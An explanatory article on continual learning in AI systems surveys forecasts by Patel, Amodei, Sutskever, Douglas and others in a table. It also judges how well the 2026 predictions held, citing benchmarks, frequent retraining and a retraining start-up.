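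Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that needs constant updating. They call this the "big world hypothesis", and they consider synthetic data a big mistake. On this view, an AI system trained in a data centre, even with a very good learning algorithm, would still have to gain broad competence by working in the world, as people do.

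Forethought thinks this would take months rather than decades. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would give an AI system over 300 years of experience in that job. To learn skills specific to one person's role, it would have to follow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

Adding researchers can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the last. If growing and measuring a crystal takes six months, a group can take 20 successive steps in ten years. Ten thousand copies of an AI system could grow more crystals in parallel, but the twentieth step would still come in the tenth year. A system that learned faster would choose better experiments and need fewer steps, but each crystal would take just as long to grow. In such a field, an AI system might therefore match human researchers without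 getting very far ahead of them.

This limits people as much as machines, so it doesn't show that AI would fall behind. But it makes frequent learning more valuable. An AI system with only 20 results to learn from in a decade would lose a lot by ignoring one until the next model comes out, though with so few results, good notes might be enough.

### Forecasts, and Douglas's prediction for 2026

The public positions differ partly because people mean different things by solving the problem.

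| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds that by 2032 AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| August 2025 | Dario Amodei | Some evidence suggests that the problem is easier than it looks |
| Late 2025 | Ilya Sutskever | Agrees with Patel that it is a major bottleneck |
| 2 December 2025 | Patel | Early versions in 2026, but human-level learning may take another 5 to 10 years |
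| By January 2026 | Sholto Douglas | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Models need far more data than people, but this probably doesn't matter |
| March 2026 | Byrnes | Longer contexts and better notes will not provide real continual learning |
| September 2026 | Forethought | AI will probably match or exceed human sample efficiency after a period of automated AI research |

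In the February interview, Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, which would explain why it needs trillions of words. He placed learning from context between people's short-term and long-term learning, and said that models adapt very well within a million tokens. He was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His remaining doubts were mostly about work that is hard to check, including fundamental scientific discovery. A commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, reports that he expected the "country of geniuses" within a few years and possibly in 2026.

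Others were more cautious. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and add new knowledge without losing the old. In May 2026 Andrew Lampinen argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that humans were still better at continual learning than AI. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that people were handling the problem by reorganising what goes into the context window. She has a commercial interest because her company, Engram, is working on ways to put new knowledge into the weights.

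As of December 2026, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if a satisfying solution means a system that keeps improving through its own work as a person does. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement from experience, although the benchmark's newest listed models date from the spring. No independent group had replicated Google's sleep framework when it was reported in the autumn, and the model that edited its own weights went back to the original weights at the start of every session. A laboratory may have something better that it hasn't released.

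The prediction looks more plausible if frequent updates and useful notes are enough. Cursor retrains its programming model every few hours, and the leading agents keep memories and skill files between sessions. Инк reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has raised $45 million to sell automatic retraining. Its customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect feedback on its work and train it further, with people still in control. The founders compare a model without this training to a brilliant graduate in a first job, and say the economy pays more for 30 years of experience. Investors evidently expect demand for this kind of training, but Инк gives no measurements of how much the models improve.

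Patel's December 2025 forecast has held up better so far. He expected early versions that would make progress but not match human learning, and that is roughly what 2026 produced. His estimate of another 5 to 10 years is much harder to judge, because it depends on how much AI systems themselves speed up the research.
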